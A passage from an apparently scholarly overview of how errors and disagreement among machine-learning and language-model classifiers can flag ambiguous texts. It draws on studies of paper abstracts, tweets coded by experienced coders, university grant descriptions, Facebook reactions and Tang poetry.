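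Wei and colleagues found that the misses fell mostly on the same papers, whichever model they used. These shared misses were only occasional for assets and options, but much more common for mathematical models, where the categories overlap. They attribute the pattern to ambiguity in the abstracts, and a quirk of one model or one run is unlikely to explain it. However, five models would also "fail" together if the expert's label was wrong, or if they had all learned the same mistaken association.

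Unstated rules can also cause errors across models. In an earlier step, the researchers asked eleven models whether a paper develops or compares a pricing model. When they added explicit rules for borderline cases to the instructions, all eleven became more accurate. GPT-5's accuracy on the same papers rose from 65% to 83%, which eliminated about half of its errors.

A text can also be ambiguous without being rich in meaning. According to Wei and colleagues, some of the difficult abstracts give too little detail about methods, while others describe papers that belong in several categories. Only the second group resembles the overlapping frames that interested Munk and colleagues, because an abstract that is merely vague offers nothing to interpret.

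Shared errors are a better signal than a single model's error, but scholars still need labels to find them. As models become more accurate, there are fewer errors to read, and a growing share of them may be mistakes in the labels. Scholars could then look for disagreement between models instead, which requires no labels and so would also work on material that nobody has coded.

The idea is older than Rettberg's article. In *Using Machine Learning to Support Qualitative Coding in Social Science*, Chen, Drouhard and colleagues (2018) proposed that machine learning should help researchers find ambiguous data instead of labelling data for them. Their tool, Aeonium, trained a separate model on each of two coders' decisions and picked out tweets the coders were likely to label differently.

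To test whether disagreement indicates ambiguity, the team asked 41 online workers to label 45 tweets about Hillary Clinton and say whether each was ambiguous. The tweets were in three groups of 15, based on how the team's experienced coders had handled them.

| Experienced coders' first labels | Their verdict after discussion | Tweets that workers called ambiguous (average out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
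| Disagreed | Ambiguous | 6.9 |
| Agreed | Ambiguous | 6.9 |
| Agreed | Unambiguous | 4.7 |

The workers' judgements only loosely followed those of the experienced coders, since the workers also found nearly a third of the "unambiguous" tweets ambiguous. Among the tweets that the coders considered ambiguous, whether the coders' first labels had agreed made no difference to the workers' judgements. Looking only for disagreement would therefore have missed the equally ambiguous tweets on which those labels agreed. Chen and colleagues left out tweets that turned out to be clear despite the coders' disagreement, because there were too few of them and most of the disagreements were due to inattention. Their test therefore can't show how often a tweet that coders disagree on is actually clear.

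Language models can also agree on the same mistake. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three models read 121,070 descriptions of grants to American universities and decide whether each grant was for research. The models disagreed on 20% of the texts. Three people read a sample of 651 texts and settled their differences by discussion. All three models differed from this human reference on 3.8% of the sample, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. A search for disagreement between the models would have missed the cases where all three gave the same label.

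The Facebook examples suggest that a scholar who looked only for disagreement between models could miss important cases. Several good models would probably agree on anger for the sarcophagus comment and love for the one about autumn leaves, and only the recorded labels show that both writers clicked "haha". Disagreement can add cases to a scholar's list, but it can't replace comparing predictions with what people actually did.

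### Later uses of the method

No published study seems to have applied Rettberg's procedure to a new dataset yet. Madsen and colleagues cite her article in support of algorithmic friction, but their example is the original Facebook experiment.

Other scholars have used errors in similar ways, without any clear link to her work. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* describes a project that searched historical books, newspapers and journals for passages in which machines seem to be alive. The researchers used misclassified passages in particular to find where writers dealt with child labour, slavery and the idea of people as "mere machines".

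*Predicting Poets' Origins from Verse* (2026) uses a classifier to predict from Tang dynasty poetry whether a poet came from the north or the south of China. For the early Tang period, it misclassified seven poets, all southerners whom it labelled northern. The researchers explain that southerners such as Yu Shinan wrote in the northern style that dominated the court. This explanation is plausible, but seven poets are a small sample, and a classifier that leaned towards "northern" for all early verse would make the same mistakes. The researchers present such errors as a source of hypotheses for close reading.
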